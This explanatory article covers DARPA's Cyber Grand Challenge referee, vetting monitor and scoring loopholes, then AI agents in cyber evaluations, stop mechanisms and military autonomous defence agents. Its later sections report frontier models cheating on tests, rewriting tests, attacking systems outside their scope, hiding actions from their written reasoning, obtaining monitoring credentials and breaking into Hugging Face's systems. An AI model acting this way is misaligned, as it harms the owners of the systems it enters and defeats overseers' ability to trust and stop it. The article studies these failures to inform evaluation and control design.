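| Network filter | 10 megabytes | Two rounds later | Test results and measurements of performance |
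| Proof of vulnerability | 10 megabytes | The next round | Whether the proof succeeded |

A proof could run for at most 15 seconds and could not save anything for the next attempt. To adjust an attack, the machine had to write a new proof and wait for another round.

Each round normally included 270 seconds of play. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive, the referee used that time to run up to 1,050 tests of normal behaviour on each program, with rivals' proofs mixed in. DARPA concealed where each connection came from, so a machine could recognise an attack only by its contents. Machines also received little feedback on the tests. DARPA's *Event FAQ* lists four percentages: tests that succeeded, timed out, could not connect, or failed because the program did the wrong thing. A machine could not try out a patch on the referee's scoring system before deploying it.

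In one round logged in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Scores as of this round*, four machines replaced the same program, and two of them, Rubeus and Xandra, also changed its network filter. These two were also the first to prove a flaw in another program. Filters were rare in the final as a whole. Price and colleagues learned from interviews that some teams avoided them because they could not predict how much a filter would slow their programs. The few filters that machines used were simple, and cut off connections that seemed to be trying to access the secret data. Replacement programs were more common. Kerner (2016), in *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*, puts the total at 421, or between four and five a round.

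### Harmless stand-ins for real attacks

As proof of a vulnerability, the referee accepted either a controlled crash, with agreed values in two registers, or a disclosure of secret data. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* defines both kinds (CFE was DARPA's abbreviation for the final).

The controlled crash showed control over the address of the program's next instruction. An attacker with that control can often run their own code, so Price and colleagues describe this proof as a proxy for taking over a program remotely, although in the contest the program only stopped.

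The other kind of proof simulated the theft of a secret. For each attempt, the referee filled a reserved part of the target's memory with random data, which the proof had to read out. In the library's program, this would be like extracting part of another reader's note, except that the stolen bytes were meaningless and changed each time the program started.

A machine therefore had to do nearly all the work of a real attack, and DARPA replaced only the damage at the end. The referee could check the result without human judgement because it had set the register values and the secret bytes. However, the contest recognised only these two effects. If the note program had let one reader delete another's notes, a machine could not have proved it, because nothing would have crashed or leaked.

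### The CGC Monitor

Each proof and patch was an outside program that DARPA ran on its own computers, and any of them could have attacked the contest itself. Thompson and Vidas (2018) call this the classic problem of running untrusted software. The government was offering up to $6.75 million in prizes and wanted to be confident that the winners had earned them. Some entrants were also among the best hackers in the world and had experience subverting contest systems.

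Thompson and Vidas worked on the CGC Monitor, a vetting system that used Simics to simulate a complete computer, including the processor and the operating system. Intel, which develops Simics, describes a model with three simulated machines: one to launch proofs, one to apply network filters and one to run the defended programs. The scored game ran on physical hardware, while the Monitor ran the same submissions again in Simics. The monitoring software ran outside the simulated machines, so a submission did not share a computer with it.

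The Monitor looked for signs that a submission had interfered with the operating system's kernel. It checked whether the kernel was executing instructions in an order that would not occur in normal operation, and whether anything had altered its records of memory or of users' permissions. It also raised an alarm if kernel code ran when it had no reason to. For example, when the note program asks the kernel to send a note, the kernel should send it and return control to the program. If the program has also gained new permissions, that is a sign of interference.

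This took a lot of computing power and specialised knowledge. The Monitor ran on 32 servers, handled hundreds of simulations at a time and completed many thousands of runs. To save time, it watched only while a competitor's software was running. Its builders had to build in knowledge of the internal workings of several versions of the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems, and they identified by hand the kernel code that should not run. According to Intel's account, building a generic monitor for the job would have been pointless.

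Thompson and Vidas found no attempt to subvert the contest. This is little evidence of how well the Monitor worked, because there was apparently no real attack for it to catch. The entrants had signed an agreement on conduct and risked losing a large prize, and a machine could attack the referee only if its builders had prepared it to do so.

DARPA had a full round to inspect a patch or filter, but it ran a proof in the next round. A proof that arrived at the end of a round might have started about 30 seconds later, so the organisers probably relied on stopping an attack soon after it began. Under DARPA's plan for the final, the referees would pause the game if they identified an attack on the contest. The equipment also paused the game automatically when log files were missing or the software on one of the organisers' computers had changed.

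### Exploits that the authors had not planned

Thompson later used the simulator to find out which flaws the machines had exploited. An analyst can learn little about the programmer's mistake from a crash alone, and the patches didn't help because most added general protections. An analyst could start at the crash and run the program backwards in the simulator to see where a corrupted value had come from. The simulator, Simics, does this by saving the computer's state at many points, then returning to one and running forward to the moment the analyst wants to see.

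The 82 sets of programs contained 109 deliberate flaws. Machines exploited 20 of the sets, half of them in ways the program's author had not intended. Six exploits used flaws the author did not know about, and four used the planted flaw in a way the author had not foreseen. But all the machines that broke into a particular program found the same flaw and exploited it in essentially the same way.

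The programmers who wrote these small programs had planted each flaw deliberately and supplied a working exploit for it, yet about half the time they still wrongly predicted how a machine would get in. DARPA's referee checked only the effect of each proof, so it could accept an attack that nobody had thought of. Comparing each proof with the supplied exploit would have led it to reject many good ones. For the same reason, an operator restricting an agent is better off specifying which effects it may have than trying to list every harmful method.

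A drawback of checking effects is that the referee could confirm that a flaw existed without identifying it. Thompson (2018) observes in *Reverse Engineering in Reverse* that the machines' attack and defence were similarly disconnected, because finding and exploiting a flaw seldom led to repairing it.

### A decoy that passed the checks

Rubeus, one of the competing machines, had a way to deceive its rivals without breaking any rule. It planted a honeypot, a decoy to attract attackers, in most of the patched programs that its rivals received to analyse. The decoy was a simple memory flaw that was easy to find and exploit on the systems where rivals analysed programs but impossible to reach on the contest's own hardware.

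*Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event* (Thompson, 2018) reports that some rivals abandoned working proofs to attack the decoy. Wiens, who had noticed the same thing while analysing the final, points out that Rubeus then stopped losing points even though its program still contained the real flaw. But the code that hid the decoy seems to have had a bug. It crashed Rubeus's programs many times and lowered its score for keeping them available, so it is unclear whether the decoy helped Rubeus overall.

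Several teams also hid back doors (secret ways in) in their patched programs in case a rival copied and used them. Price and colleagues found that no machine ever used a rival's patched program.

These programs passed inspection because DARPA was looking for attacks on the contest, and the decoys and back doors were aimed at other players. The honeypot also shows a weakness in checking software by simulation, since a program that behaves differently under analysis may behave well during the check and badly afterwards. DARPA listed such differences in execution among the threats to the final.

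### Submit-and-check for language-model agents

When an agent has a command line, no referee checks its commands before they run. The computer runs each command, and a supervisor may read about it later in a log. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's computers days before OpenAI knew. There is also no fixed list of commands for a referee to check.

A submit-and-check design would restore the list and the delay. Suppose the library asks an agent to stop its note program from leaking other readers' notes. The agent receives a copy of the source code and may submit either a changed version of the program or an input to try on a test copy filled with invented notes. A referee runs each submission on an isolated computer and reports whether the leak occurred and how many normal tests passed. If a change passes, a staff member reads and installs it. The agent has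 what it needs to find the missing check, demonstrate the leak and repair it, but it cannot read the real notes, restart the server or contact anyone outside.

Suppose the leak happens only with an old software package that is installed on the live server but not on the test copy. An agent with a command line could look up the version in seconds. The restricted agent can't, because nobody included a version check in its list of actions. It might submit one sensible change after another without reproducing the fault, until someone noticed and added the package to the test copy or gave the agent a new type of request.

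Even when the list is adequate, waiting for the referee slows the work. Finding a fault often takes dozens of small checks, each suggested by the last. A round in 2016 lasted about five minutes, and at that pace fifty checks would take more than four hours. An automatic referee could answer much faster, but a person approving each step could not.

Restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness much less when the desired result is a file that someone can test. The AI Cyber Challenge asked language-model systems for proofs and patches, and its organisers kept a form of the 2016 procedure. Its *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) provides for completeness checks and automatic verification of submissions, followed by analysis and audits after each round. Inside their own workspaces, the systems could use debuggers and other tools without submitting each command. This compromise keeps most of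 an agent's usefulness, but the checks cover only what the agent submits, so the workspace must be isolated well enough to prevent harm from anything else it does.

OpenAI's products use a looser method, in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions. The agent keeps its open-ended set of commands and most of its speed. But the method depends on recognising which actions are risky, and a series of commands can do harm even if each looks routine. DARPA's referee did not have to separate risky actions from routine ones because every move in the game went through it.

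Checking an agent's submissions would also be harder than checking those of 2016. A program on DECREE could make only seven kinds of system call, whereas a patch for ordinary software may legitimately need to open files or contact other computers. Tests can miss a great deal, as they did with the coding agent's faulty patches in the study of the AI Cyber Challenge. Those faults were accidental as far as anyone knows, and deliberately hidden harm would probably be harder to spot.

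Agents that share a referee can also use it to communicate. DARPA could accept the risk of sending every patch to all the machines because the worst a rival could put in one was a decoy, a back door or code that disrupted analysis. A language-model agent could put a plan or a request for help in a comment, much as OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in a service meant for software packages. An operator could reduce that risk by returning results only to the agent that made the submission, but the agents could then not build on one another's legitimate work.

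## Scoring: what the machines were rewarded for and what they did

The referee decided whether a proof or a patch worked, and a formula turned the results into points. Price and colleagues designed the scoring with four aims. It had to treat different methods of finding or fixing flaws fairly, discourage teams from colluding, and put the machines under the real-world pressures that security products face. It also had to be fully automatic, because the machines would submit far more than experts could judge by hand.

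### Why the designers multiplied

In each round of the final, a machine's score for each program was:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ranged from 0 to 1. It fell if the machine's copy of the program failed the organisers' tests or needed over five per cent more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in that copy during the round, and 1 if any rival did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six opponents that the machine successfully attacked.

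A machine that repaired the library's note program perfectly, kept every rival out and broke into three of the six other copies would earn 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 100, or 300 of a possible 400 points. The hurried librarian's fix, which stops the program from returning notes at all, would fail most of the tests, so availability and the whole score would drop close to zero, however secure the program had become. If the three terms had been added instead, this useless program would have kept its points for security. The designers multiplied the terms to signal that every part mattered and that a machine could not win by excelling at only one.

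The 2015 qualifier used the same three terms but measured security differently. The organisers had a working proof for every flaw they had planted, and they ran these proofs against each team's patched program. If the program blocked none of them, security was 0 and so was the score. Proofs from other teams could affect only part of the security term, because the designers feared collusion. Anyone could enter the qualifier online, so a team could have registered fake teams and had them submit proofs it already knew how to block, raising its security score without making its software safer.

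For the final, the designers stopped using the organisers' proofs because they expected the machines to keep changing their programs, which would soon make proofs written in advance fail. The security score then depended entirely on what rivals managed to prove. Price and colleagues compare four strategies. They assume that patches do no damage and that, in the final, there is a single opponent that does nothing. The figures are for one program, before multiplying by 100.

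| Strategy | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

### How an idle machine could have come third

Mayhem won the final despite stalling for much of it, which led fuzyll to ask how a machine that did nothing would have scored. Each round, such a machine would have got 200 points for each program that nobody exploited and 100 for each program that somebody did. In round 9, the machines exploited five of the 15 programs in play, so the idle machine would have earned 10 × 200 + 5 × 100, or 2,500 points. Mayhem, which was working well at the time, earned 3,099, but four of the seven machines earned less than 2,500.

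Over the whole final, the idle machine would have scored 258,500 points. That is less than Mayhem's 270,042 and Xandra's 262,036 but more than Mechanical Phish's 254,452, so it would have taken third place and $750,000. Fuzyll's table also shows that Mayhem built its lead over the idle machine in the first 30 of the 96 rounds. It was 11,701 points ahead at that point and finished 11,542 ahead. From round 71 to round 94, Mayhem scored exactly what the idle machine would have.

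Fuzyll gives two caveats. He took the organisers' scores on trust, and he counted a program as exploited only in rounds when a proof succeeded against a real machine. A proof that failed because every rival had patched might still have worked against an idle machine, so the idle machine's true total could be lower.

Team Shellphish used a harsher assumption in its own calculation. Once any machine had exploited a program, the team counted the idle machine as exploited in every later round in which that program was in play. The idle machine still came third, with 255,678 points, but by only 1,226.

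An idle machine's exact placing is less certain because the referee measured availability unevenly. Even in a program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, availability scores averaged 0.9985 for Jima and 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. If an idle machine had received Mechanical Phish's average throughout the final, it would have lost about 1.8 per cent of its points. That would have put fuzyll's total for it just below third place, but still ahead of four of the seven machines.

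Fuzyll still defends the design. DARPA wanted machines that understood a flaw well enough to prove it and repair it, and he argues that only a machine with both a proof and a patch could score consistently. He takes the idle machine's result as evidence of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines were. A perfect machine would have earned 6,000 points in round 9, which partly supports his view. But the formula gave the same security score to a well-repaired program and to a faulty one that nobody had successfully attacked, and the machines exploited only about a quarter of the programs. Price and colleagues concede that using the organisers' proofs in the final might have given teams more reason to patch and shown more clearly how well their machines could do it.

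### Patches that cost more than they saved

A machine usually lost about 200 points from the round of downtime after a new patch. It lost 100 points for each round in which a rival attacked it successfully. Patching a program before any attack was therefore worthwhile only if the patch blocked attacks in more than two later rounds, and most programs were never attacked.

Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything and lost about 17,000 points to this downtime. Its builders later calculated that it would have scored 267,065 and come second if it had never patched. If it had patched each program only after launching its own attack on it, it would have scored 271,506 and won, for a prize of $2 million instead of $750,000. The team calls these recalculations fantasy, since every other team could also undo its mistakes. But they do show that a machine could lose points by defending programs that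 nobody could attack.

The designers also hoped that penalties for extra time and memory would push teams towards narrow repairs, such as the library's one-line check, and away from general protections. But the contest's programs were so small that one additional page of memory could reduce a score to zero. To make the measurements less sensitive, the organisers padded every program with a PDF document and a pointless calculation that processed it. Teams could discover this padding during practice sessions and remove it. The time and memory they saved offset the overhead of the general protections that the designers had wanted to discourage, and many patched programs used less of both than the originals.

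The designers expected teams to move heavy computation into their network filters, so the performance score included the resulting delay. Uncertainty about this delay discouraged teams from using filters, and according to Team Shellphish, only two of the seven did.

### Attacks with a second purpose

One team found a way to lower its rivals' availability. Its proof stole the secret data, scored, and then kept the victim's program running in an endless loop. This used up processor time and could slow other programs on the same server, so the victim would have had trouble telling which program was causing the problem. The designers had tried to prevent overload attacks by limiting how often a machine could launch its proofs, but they had not thought of this one. Price and colleagues call it "a clever hack". They did not measure how many points the victims lost, but the effect could have been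 substantial, since at least two teams slowed their own programs badly by installing faulty patches.

Failed proofs carried no penalty, so several machines launched proofs even when they had none that worked. One guessed the secret bytes at random and was right once. At least twice, it replaced a working proof with a random guess and stopped scoring. Like Mayhem's bluffs, useless attacks could waste rivals' time, and they made real attacks harder to spot.

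Price and colleagues came to think DARPA should not have kept the exact performance formula secret, because "you get what you measure" holds only if competitors know what is being measured. Trail of Bits and at least one other team designed their patches around the wrong kinds of overhead.

### Scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge

In its second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), DARPA published the formula and added points instead of multiplying them. AIxCC (2025) offered up to six points for a patch, two for a proof and one for a correct verdict on another tool's warning. A report that correctly linked a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw could earn seven points, but a wrong link lost as many as a correct one would have gained. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers based these values on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. Proofs,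 patches and verdicts lost up to half their value as the deadline approached.

Because every point required a submission, an idle system would have scored nothing. The organisers also dealt with the random proofs of 2016 by multiplying a system's total for each task by:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions on that task that were accurate. The penalty is negligible at 90 per cent accuracy, 6 per cent at 50 per cent accuracy, 13 per cent at 40 per cent and 41 per cent at 20 per cent. A few mistakes therefore had little effect on a system's score, but a long series of guesses could lower it substantially.

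The multiplier changed the final ranking. Theori's RoboDuck earned more points than Buttercup before penalties, but fewer than a third of its patches were accurate. It lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 behind Buttercup. Most of its invalid submissions came in bursts on a few tasks, so the overall percentage understates its accuracy on the other tasks.

The organisers also made better use of competition between teams. A patch scored only if it stopped every known proof of the flaw, including those submitted by rivals. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could use its proofs to defeat other teams' patches and lower their accuracy multipliers. Doing so would expose incomplete repairs, which is useful to the software's owner, whereas the endless loops of 2016 had only wasted processor time.

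AIxCC's organisers acknowledged that they could not rule out loopholes, so they added written rules. They banned patches that merely hid a flaw, such as one that stopped a memory error by deleting every instruction that released memory. They also banned exploiting the scoring formula without addressing vulnerabilities, and said they would audit the results. Teams that were unsure about a strategy could ask the organisers beforehand. The rules were meant for the systems' builders, who could read the rules and had a prize to lose.

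### Cheating by language-model agents in cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied what agents do when they can look for loopholes themselves. In its cyber tests, a model must find a hidden flag by hacking a simulated system, within a stated scope and set of rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside that scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal by an unintended route. This is close to reward hacking, although the definition also covers failed attempts.

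AISI had an AI monitor read the full record of each run. All five models it examined had tried to cheat, and nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4 per cent |
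| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8 per cent |

The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software for answers. AISI reviews records by hand before it publishes a model's results, and it believes no successful cheating has inflated those results.

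In one test, an AISI setup error made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. OpenAI's agents had also been working on impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face, but impossible tasks do not explain every case. Over four days in late July 2026, agents made 122 attempts at two other AISI challenges. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI as finding 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Some of the prompts contained mistakes, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

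It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no such trend and thinks that a model's training matters a great deal. *Background*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally did cheat more. The two results may be compatible, because the researchers had made the tasks impossible to complete without cheating, and more capable models were presumably better at finding a way to cheat.

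### How much cheating distorts the scores

Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, looked for successful cheating in the centre's old test records. They found it in at least 0.3 per cent of the records for Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag problems, where models had found published solutions online. For the centre's own version of CVE-Bench, the figure was at least 4.8 per cent. In that test, an agent must use a known flaw to produce a certain effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. CAISI found that several models had overloaded the server instead of using the flaw, and the automatic scorer had given them full marks.

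DARPA's referee also checked only effects, and it benefited from accepting exploits that no one had planned. But the effects it checked were stronger evidence of a real exploit. A 2016 machine could hardly set two registers to agreed values, or read out fresh secret data, without one, whereas there are many ways to make a server stop responding. CVE-Bench's creators later closed two loopholes, and ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the agents' success rates fell.

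A larger study, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that flags are weaker evidence of hacking skill than most test designers assume. It examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag problems from four collections, in which the models obtained 1,056 flags. The records showed the model carrying out an actual exploit for 62 to 87 per cent of these flags, depending on the collection. When the researchers counted only those, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 per cent and the ranking of the models changed.

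Most of the remaining flags are probably not the result of cheating. Some problems left the flag where a model could read it. Another 127 flags first appeared in a model's written reasoning, and human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of those and memorised nine in training. AI judges classified most of the cases. Security researchers rechecked a tenth of them and agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that the record did not show one. The study is therefore stronger evidence of poorly designed problems than of model misbehaviour, but a developer who relied on the raw scores would still overestimate what the models can do.

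Cheating can also make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete with a 50% success rate. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

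### Loopholes that builders plan and loopholes that agents find

In 2016, people found the loopholes by reading the rules and experimenting in practice sessions, then programmed what they had learned into their machines. The machine that left its rivals' programs in endless loops was following its builders' instructions and had not worked out that slower rivals would score less. No machine could have discovered another loophole during the final. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes a threat in which an agent explores its environment to complete a task and comes across a weakness in the test, such as in the program that reads its answers or in the limits on how it may work. The agent's developers may not know about the weakness until the agent uses it.

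Rules and penalties work less well against this kind of loophole. A builder can ask the organisers about a doubtful tactic, or leave it out for fear of disqualification. AISI's models also had rules, but some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Punishing a model afterwards helps only if its developer uses the case in training. Training can also reinforce the behaviour, as OpenAI found when its agents earned rewards after probing the systems around them.

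It is also harder to find out what happened with AI models. Price and colleagues learned about several tactics by interviewing the teams after the final. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not reliably admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a dependable record either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87 per cent. Evaluators therefore have to check an agent's actions as well as what it writes.

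Price and colleagues advise designers to test a formula by imagining teams that only attack, only defend or do nothing. This is still worth doing, but it covers only strategies the designers can think of. In 2016 strategies were limited because a machine could affect its score only through what it submitted to the referee. An agent with a command line may also reach the files, tests or programs that determine its score, unless its operators keep them elsewhere. In one set of coding tests, CAISI saw models rewrite the tests that would judge their work. The changes gained them nothing because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading.

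Operators can protect the scoring system like this without hiding how it works. In 2016, secrecy about the formula led teams to build the wrong patches. In 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scoring check that did not exist, if METR is right about their motives. Telling the agents how the test was scored might have removed that reason for the attack, as long as the answers and the scoring system stayed out of their reach.

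## Human authority over a running system, in contests and in military use

Isolation, a referee and a careful scoring formula can all fail while a system is running, and someone may then have to stop it. That person needs the authority to act, a stop mechanism that works, and enough information to see that something has gone wrong.

In DARPA's 2016 contest, different people had authority over the machines and knowledge of how they worked. The teams understood their machines but could not intervene during play. When Mayhem stalled, DARPA refused its builders a reboot. The organisers could pause the whole game. According to the Department of Defense, eight expert referees watched the machines' output, but they had not built the machines and had to judge them from the outside.

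The rule against human intervention was safe because the contest took place in a closed setting. A machine that malfunctioned on the stage lost points for its team, and nobody outside the contest depended on it. On a live network, the same rule would have left a malfunctioning machine attacking the wrong computers until the organisers noticed.

### A runaway program at Xerox

Around 1980, researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had to stop a program on a live network. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) explains that the centre had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, many of which sat idle at night. The researchers wrote a program, which they called a worm, that copied itself onto idle machines so that they could share one large computation. The copies, or segments, regularly reported to one another. When one stopped reporting, the others treated it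 as failed and looked for a new machine to replace it.

The researchers had limited what a worm could do. It had to check whether a machine was idle, and it could not force a restart on an Alto that was running something else. Users could take their machines back by restarting them. The worm also had no code for operating a disk, so it could not overwrite one left in the drive.

One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines. The next morning they found dozens of machines apparently crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the worm's program had been corrupted as it moved between machines, so that each new copy would crash as it started and the worm would keep looking for another machine. They could not tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of the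 machines that might have been running it were in locked rooms.

They had prepared for something like this because of an "ill-formed but very real concern". They used a separate control program to send a special packet over the network, commanding every running worm to stop, whatever else it was doing. All the worms stopped, leaving 100 dead machines around the building.

The packet went to every machine, so the researchers did not need to know where the worm was. It also helped that the suspected corruption was in the start-up code and had not damaged the part of the program that responded to the packet. Restarting machines one at a time had failed because the surviving segments kept spreading. OpenAI had a comparable problem in July 2026. Agents running on one model had been stopped, but the keys they had stored remained, and agents running on another model used them.

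Lost communication caused another kind of runaway. If someone disconnected the middle of the network, each half of a two-machine worm treated the other as failed and started a replacement on another machine. When the connection returned, there were two worms occupying four machines. A link that carried messages in only one direction could also make a worm grow.

The researchers added two safeguards. A segment that kept failing to receive reports would shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the source of the trouble. A separate program, the "worm watcher", monitored the network, kept a log and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set limit. After the initial tests, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. The safeguards complement each other because a broken network would keep a stop packet from reaching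 some machines, but a segment can shut itself down without receiving any message.

The stop packet worked only because the worm's programmers had written a response to it and the worm could not rewrite its own code. Agents that can take over the computers around them might disable such a response. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A stop mechanism for agents like these has to act on something they cannot reach, such as the electricity supply, the network hardware or separately controlled servers that run the model.

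### Welchia's uninvited repairs

PARC's users had agreed to let worms use their idle machines. In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that repaired Windows computers without their owners' permission. It got in through a flaw that another worm, Blaster, was already exploiting. It then deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw and restarted the computer.

Welchia also searched for more computers to enter. Each repair might have been harmless by itself, but thousands of infected machines were searching at once, and their traffic slowed or blocked whole networks, including the one that the US Navy and Marine Corps shared.

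If such a worm had added the missing check to the library's note program, readers' notes would have been safer. But the staff would have faced an unexplained midday restart and a network too busy to use. They might have been holding the patch back because it conflicted with their catalogue software, which the worm's author could not have known.

Owners could remove Welchia from their own machines, but no one could stop the worm as a whole. Its author had programmed it to delete itself once 2004 began, which limited how long it lasted but not the traffic it generated before then. Welchia was crude, and a well-funded programme would presumably do better, but it would still be changing computers whose owners knew more about them than the people running the programme did.

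### DARPA's agents for other people's networks

In August 2017, a year after the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA invited proposals for a much more careful version of the same idea. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017) concerned botnets, which are large groups of hijacked computers used together for crime, spying or attacks. Most of the computers belong to neutral third parties, so better security on the military's own networks would not remove the threat. In slides for prospective bidders, Keromytis (2017), the programme's manager, described the goal as "Internet-scale counter-cyber operations".

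DARPA wanted software that would find infected networks, enter them through publicly known flaws and insert an autonomous agent. The agent would move through the network to the infected devices and neutralise the hostile software on them, or at least block its communications. DARPA wrote that the method had to work even when the owners did not know about the infection and did not help remove it, because otherwise it could not reach the necessary scale. The call required the work to respect privacy and other legal authorities.

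The programme addressed some limitations of the 2016 machines. DARPA asked for automatic exploits against complex software on real operating systems, and for coverage of flaws other than the memory errors that had dominated the contest.

DARPA named side effects as the main risk. It judged existing methods of active defence too imprecise and unpredictable, and warned that they could disrupt the computers they were supposed to help. An exploit might destabilise a device, especially if the system had misidentified it. The agent would also have to navigate networks it knew only partly or not at all, and the rules for an operation might put some of those networks or devices off limits.

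In its call, DARPA therefore asked for exploits that would be safe even on misidentified devices, and for limits on where an agent could move. An agent had to remove itself cleanly when it finished or if it found no botnet. DARPA also wanted the teams to verify the agents' code and rules of operation, and it set rising targets for three 16-month phases.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
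| Share of the world's internet addresses characterised | 5 per cent | 25 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying networks | 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Share of the agent's code verified | 30 per cent | 75 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Simulated network layouts for trials of the agent | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |

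Even 95 per cent accuracy could send agents into many healthy networks. Suppose one network in every hundred is infected, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time for both infected and healthy networks. Among 10,000 networks, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 infected ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so about five in six flagged networks would have no botnet. The real proportions could be very different, and DARPA did not define accuracy this way. But agents instructed to leave a network that turns out to be clean would do so only after breaking in.

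Formal verification can prove mathematically that an agent will obey its rules, for example that it will never leave a certain range of addresses. But the proof cannot show that the range is correct, or that no hospital has put a fragile device inside it.

DARPA required proposals for the agents to say when an agent would shut itself down, but it did not list a command for stopping one remotely. A team could have added such a command, but the network's owners, who would be harmed by any mistake, could hardly have used it without knowing the agent was there. DARPA did say that stealth was not a priority, so an alert owner might have noticed signs of it.

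DARPA awarded contracts the following April, including one worth $7.9 million reported in *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2018). The programme was still running in summer 2020, when Janes (2020) described it as one of the agency's flagship cyber operations efforts. The call describes what DARPA wanted. Meeting its targets in simulation would not have shown that an agent was safe on a stranger's network.

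### NATO's agents that may lose contact

A NATO research group set up in 2016 designed agents for the alliance's equipment. Its report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), assumes that hostile software will get into military networks and weapon systems during a war. The group proposed placing agents inside those systems to hunt that software, largely without human direction. A later overview, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), describes such an agent as one that takes action as well as monitoring.

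The group had reasons besides speed. Kott, Pihelgas and Panico (2018) argue in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* that security staff cannot easily reach an isolated vehicle or a remote sensor, and could not react fast enough if they did. An ordinary company sends its security alerts to analysts in a central office, who decide what to do. A vehicle cannot do this while the enemy is jamming its radio link, and its crew probably has neither the time nor the training to fight malware.

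The designers accept that an agent might break a friendly computer or delete important data, and they weigh that risk against the harm the enemy could do if the agent did nothing. They limit destructive actions to the agent's host computer and subject them to rules of engagement. They also want a human controller to be able to watch and redirect the agent whenever communications allow.

It is difficult to decide what an agent should do when it loses contact with its operators. The PARC researchers could let an isolated segment shut itself down because another machine would take over its work. If a military agent did the same, an enemy could switch off the defence by jamming the radio. If it kept all its powers, nobody could correct a mistake until the link returned. A compromise would be to reduce the agent's powers while it is out of contact. It could still block a suspicious connection,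 for example, but could not delete anything. This would weaken the vehicle's defence when it might be needed most, but the agent could do less damage by mistake.

### The argument from machine speed

After the 2016 final, DARPA's deputy director, Steven Walker (not Mike Walker, who ran the contest), predicted that people would count the effects of cyber attacks in "minutes and seconds" rather than months or days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smart People and Smart Machines*. He concluded that the Pentagon could not defend its networks with large numbers of people and would have to automate.

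The argument for letting defensive software act before a person approves is that an attack can spread within seconds, while a person needs minutes to understand an alert and decide on a response. If someone has to approve every defensive action, the approval will often come after the damage.

The usual reply is that people can keep control without approving each action. They can decide in advance which actions an agent may take, on which computers and for how long, and keep the power to stop it. Walker did not expect machines to replace people completely, and he hoped for systems that could explain themselves to their users.

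History supports both sides. SQL Slammer, the worm that DARPA imitated in the final, infected most of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, which left no time for anyone to approve countermeasures. The attack on Hugging Face took many hours, so a person who understood what was happening could have stopped it. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took hours after the decisive alert to begin stopping the runs. Most of that delay came from people struggling to recognise the problem and decide what to do, which a faster machine would not have fixed.

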